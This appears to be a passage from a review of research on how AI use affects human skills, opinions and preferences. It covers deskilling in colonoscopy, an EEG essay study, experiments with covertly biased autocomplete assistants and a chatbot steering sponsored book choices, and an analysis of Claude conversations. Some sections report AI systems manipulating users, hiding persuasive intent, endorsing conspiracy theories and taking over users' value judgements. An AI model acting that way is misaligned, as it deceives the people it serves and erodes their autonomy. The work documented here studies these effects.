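In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some decline in unaided detection may be acceptable. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is absent or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and having doctors regularly practise with it switched off.

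The Polish figures give this argument limited support. In examinations without AI, doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before AI was introduced and 0.063 after, and they found six cancers before and eight after. The additional misses may therefore have been mostly less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to detect a modest fall. But there was no sign on days with AI that doctors had turned their attention to something more useful. They found adenomas less often on those days than they had when working alone before AI was introduced.

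Doctors also need the skill while the AI is running, because a doctor who can no longer find what the AI misses is less useful as a check on it. Taib and colleagues found that mammogram readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed with the AI on than with it off.

Replying to this and other letters, three researchers from the Polish study call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. One option they proposed in the original paper is a randomised crossover trial, in which some doctors would get AI first and others later, so that a change in patients or workload would affect both groups at the same time.

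### Essays, ChatGPT and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of AI and thinking over several months, compared three groups of people writing essays. The study, done at MIT, used electrodes on the scalps of 54 people to record their brains' electrical activity as they wrote. One group of 18 wrote with ChatGPT, a second with a search engine and a third with no tools. Each group kept to its method for three sessions.

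In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part in this session. All four sessions took place within four months.

Over the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different electrodes are linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that these differences didn't completely disappear when the ChatGPT users wrote alone in the fourth session. The researchers called the result "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but think less well later.

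News of the study spread widely, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. In the most detailed criticism, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

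Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 separate analyses of the brain recordings. Even if there were no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 significant results by chance. Kosmyna's team corrected for this in some cases, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell how consistently.

They also object to the study's interpretation of connectivity. The study counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections doesn't necessarily have less brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a different writing strategy or lower motivation.

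The quoting test is easier to understand, but it may be a poor measure of memory or thinking, because people naturally find it harder to quote sentences ChatGPT wrote for them than sentences they wrote themselves. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who had no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that cognitive debt grows as people get more outside help. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

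### Whether the essay study shows a lasting loss

The fourth session is the only part of the study that could show a lasting effect, and it has the weakest design. The ChatGPT users hadn't written an essay without help earlier in the study, so there was no unaided baseline to measure a decline against. The comparison group had already practised writing unaided three times. Even a real difference between the groups could therefore mean only that the ChatGPT users had less practice at writing unaided, as in several of the shorter experiments.

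Participants in the fourth session also wrote on topics they had seen before. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups that write on a familiar topic without changing tools, which would help separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic.

If ChatGPT stays available, few people will need to recite their essays from memory, but they may still have to defend an argument in a seminar or notice that a paragraph is wrong. According to Stanković and colleagues, Kosmyna's team did ask participants about their arguments but didn't report the answers, which would have better shown whether participants understood what they had submitted.

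Records from ordinary studying can cover many more people and much longer periods. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on problems that AI could easily do for them, and they did persistently worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. This is better evidence of lasting harm than the essay study, though other changes in education over those years may have contributed. The gap in their knowledge matters even if AI remains available, at least for students who need that knowledge to judge its answers. But students who skipped the practice may never have learned the material, rather than learning it and then losing the skill.

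## Opinions and preferences under AI suggestions

A supervised test can show that a student never learned some algebra, but preferences have no right answers to test against. Suppose a man wants a quiet novel, talks to a chatbot and buys a thriller. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the chatbot talked him into it or told him something he was glad to know, or whether his mood simply changed while they talked.

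Asking people beforehand what they want solves only part of the problem. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of research to argue that people hold several kinds of preference at once, from passing urges to lasting values, and that these can conflict. Preferences also shift with age, hunger and time. People often form a preference only when someone asks about it. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. A questionnaire before the chat may therefore create part of the preference it records.

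### Settling for something near the average

People can also end up with something they didn't quite want without changing their minds at all. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who use an AI for tasks that are a matter of taste, such as how to slant a news article. Telling the AI exactly what they want takes effort, which the model measures by the fall in entropy, as in rational inattention. So they tell it less, and the AI fills the gaps with what the average person would want. In a simple version:

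output = w × own preference + (1 − w) × average preference

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the effort a person puts into explaining her preference. If w is 0.6, someone whose preference is 10 units from the mean gets an output 6 units from it. The variance across users (the average squared distance from the mean) therefore falls to 0.6², or 36 per cent of its original value. This assumes that instructions are incomplete but never misleading. In the full model, brief instructions also misstate preferences at random, which adds back some variance, so with the same w it would fall only to 60 per cent.

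In the full model, people also choose how much effort to put in. The table applies the model's equations to four people, using the cost of effort from Castro and colleagues' own illustration and a standard deviation of 10 units.

| Distance of preference from average | Average distance of output from average | Typical gap between output and preference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
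| 30 | 25.6 | 5.7 |

The first two people accept the AI's default because explaining themselves isn't worth the trouble. About 61 per cent of users would do the same, while people with very rare tastes do the work themselves. The second person loses most, because their taste is unusual enough for the default to fit badly but not unusual enough to justify correcting it.

The effect could build up if companies train later models on these outputs. A model trained on a narrower range of work treats unusual requests as less likely, so instructions that used to move the output 6 units from the average would move it only about 4.7.

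Castro and colleagues didn't test this theory on people. It also assumes that users know exactly what they want and that their tastes stay fixed, so only the work they produce narrows. But the model shows how an AI's slant could spread without persuading anyone. If the AI's default is 5 units to one side of the true average and w is 0.6, everyone's output moves 2 units that way, including the output of people who disagree with the slant.

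### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments have tested whether AI writing suggestions change people's opinions as well as their text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side.

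People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people without one to argue its side in a given sentence. Hurrying explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but those who took four to six minutes also leaned towards the assistant's view. People with an assistant still did most of the writing themselves, accepting no suggestions in 63 per cent of their sentences on average and taking only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant.

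In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of participants whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

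Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. The experiment therefore can't show which individuals changed their minds. It also can't separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading a few one-sided arguments, which might have swayed people just as much on paper.

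Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers addressed both problems in two later experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, some wrote alone, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they started. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. That could mean about half of those who used it moved one step, such as from "not sure" to leaning towards yes.

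The list had a weaker effect than the assistant. If people had only been learning from the arguments, the two should have worked about equally well, so something about writing with the assistant seems to matter. But people may have skimmed the list, while a suggestion that appears mid-sentence is hard to ignore.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted no suggestions, so people probably didn't change their views only to match words they had copied. Those who accepted none may still have written a more one-sided essay after reading the suggestions, then inferred their opinions from what they had written. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

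In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while people without one didn't shift, which is good evidence that the change wasn't just opinions drifting over time.

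### Warnings that made no difference

Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers had expected that telling people about the bias would protect them.

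People warned about a wrong fact can check it, but someone warned that an assistant leans against the death penalty has to work out how far her own view has moved. She has nothing to compare it with unless she wrote down what she thought beforehand. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, which resembles the designs that make people answer before they see advice. None of the groups in the news accounts worked this way, so the habit is sensible but untested.

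Naaman also suggested that such effects could decide an election, since "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That goes well beyond the results. The researchers measured opinions shortly after people wrote a single essay with an assistant that had deliberately been made one-sided, and they don't know whether the shift lasted. Voters also hear from other people and sources in the weeks before they vote.

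### Steering people towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether AI can change what people choose for themselves, rather than the opinions they give in a survey. Their 2,012 participants, all frequent readers of e-books, picked a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

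Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Afterwards, everyone could say whether they had noticed any steering and name the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who had noticed no steering.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
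|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion changed about 39 of every 100 choices compared with the search page. Placing books first had little effect by itself, even in a chat, so the change came from what the chatbot wrote about them. The five models did not differ detectably.

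The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could be chance. As with the writing assistants, knowing about the influence didn't do much to stop it. That group's detection score of 35.1 per cent probably understates how many people were aware of it, since Salvi and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't count openly labelled promotion as bias.

Without labels, only 22.3 per cent of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any steering, but those who did usually named the books it was promoting. Steering was harder to notice when the chatbot hid its intent, but it was also weaker. Chance alone would have led people to choose the promoted books 20 per cent of the time. The chatbot raised that by 41 percentage points when it didn't hide its intent and by 21 when it did.

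It is harder to say whether anyone was worse off. Sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, because the researchers had picked them at random. Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so few can have cared much which one they got. Kanwal and Tran note that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were already weak. Steering someone's choice of surgeon or pension may be much harder.

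The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so surprise can't fully explain it. On the search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

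### Which advisers people choose and which tasks they keep

People don't always want an AI to decide for them, or even to agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues reported how 121 people chose between three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. The researchers used a questionnaire to find out which of two competing values, such as kindness and achievement, each person ranked higher, and treated the option that matched that value as the person's preferred decision.

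| Adviser, for someone who ranks kindness higher | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay at home | Friendship lasts if you don't overstretch yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people looking for advice may appreciate an alternative based on their own values. A simpler explanation is that participants chose an adviser who agreed with them. Two of the three advisers recommended the party, so anyone who wanted to stay at home had only one adviser who agreed. The researchers never asked participants what they would do, and a general questionnaire about values is only a rough guide to that. If participants favoured the other option in 40 per cent of cases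 and everyone chose an adviser who agreed with them, the result would look the same.

The other main finding, which doesn't depend on that assumption, is that participants were less willing to let an adviser act for them than to consult one. When they considered new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job applicants, they could also turn down all three advisers. For the same tasks, they did so in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult and 38 per cent of choices about whom to let act for them. They turned down all three in 27 per cent of choices about drafting messages to friends. People with a stronger preference for one value over its rival were more likely to write those messages themselves. The choices were hypothetical, so participants gave up no time by refusing help.

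Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do all of them. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. People wanted no AI involvement in 31.8 per cent of answers about mental health and emotional support, compared with 10.4 per cent for travel. They were most willing to hand over communication tasks, where 25.3 per cent of answers favoured having the AI do the whole task. Many wanted a mixture, such as an AI that finds an appointment but asks before confirming it.

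People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Each extra point of worry was associated with a drop of less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Trust in the AI mattered about six times as much. So people seem to keep some tasks because they value doing them, but participants gave more weight to whether they could trust the AI with the job. All of them had used AI before, and most viewed it favourably. What people say they would keep may also differ from what they do when they are busy.

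### Handing value judgements to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used software to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude without the researchers reading them. The ratings covered three risks: that a user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions and take actions that should express the user's own values.

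In some conversations, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user. In others, it wrote full romantic messages and said how many hours to wait before sending them, and users repeatedly came back for the next one.

The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and severe cases of handing over value judgements were rarer still. Even these low rates would add up to many conversations, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects, especially relationships and lifestyle, so an average that includes programming questions understates the risk for someone asking about their marriage.

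These rates count conversations that *could* distort a person's judgement. A transcript seldom shows what the user valued before or after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found some signs of actual harm, but only of the other two kinds. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages it had drafted and regretted them, writing comments such as "it wasn't me", so they still knew what they would have wanted to say.

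In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects a change in Claude, in its users, or in who leaves ratings. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. They may have enjoyed flattery that didn't help them, or they may have wanted someone else to decide and been content with the result.

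### Delegating a choice or losing a preference

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Someone who asks an AI to book the cheapest flight has delegated a choice but kept the preference behind it. She could still say what she wants, and she would object if the ticket were expensive. The refusals that Park and colleagues recorded also suggest that people can distinguish asking for advice from giving up control, at least when a researcher asks them.

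Castro and colleagues' model can be used to design a test for a lost preference. A woman whose taste is 10 units from the average might produce work only 6 units from it with AI. If she was only saving effort, she should go back to 10 when she works alone. If she now stops at 7, and similar people who never used the AI haven't moved, the AI has probably changed what she wants. Like a test for deskilling, this requires measuring people before they use the AI and again some weeks after they stop. Adding a group that reads the same arguments without an AI would help separate the effect of the AI from learning. Williams-Ceci and colleagues took the early measurement in one experiment and included a group that only read arguments in the other, but they didn't do the later test. Salvi and colleagues studied a choice with real consequences, but only in a single session.

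A person might also lose a preference without gaining another. Researchers could look for this by having people rank the same ten books twice, a week apart and without help, both before and after a period of heavy AI use. If the two rankings agreed less after that period, while a comparison group's stayed as consistent as before, the AI users' tastes would have become vaguer, even if their average ranking hadn't changed.

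None of this shows whether a change is bad. Kanwal and Tran propose asking whether people endorse the change on reflection, and the second offer of a dollar in the book experiment was a crude version of this test. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) raise a difficulty with it in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They predict that people who depend on AI for long enough will come to experience the dependence as a preference, which they call preference inversion. They have no data showing that this happens, but if it does, people would sincerely approve of what they had lost, and asking them afterwards would not reveal the loss. Researchers would have to ask in advance which decisions people wanted to keep making for themselves, then check a year later how many of those they were still making.
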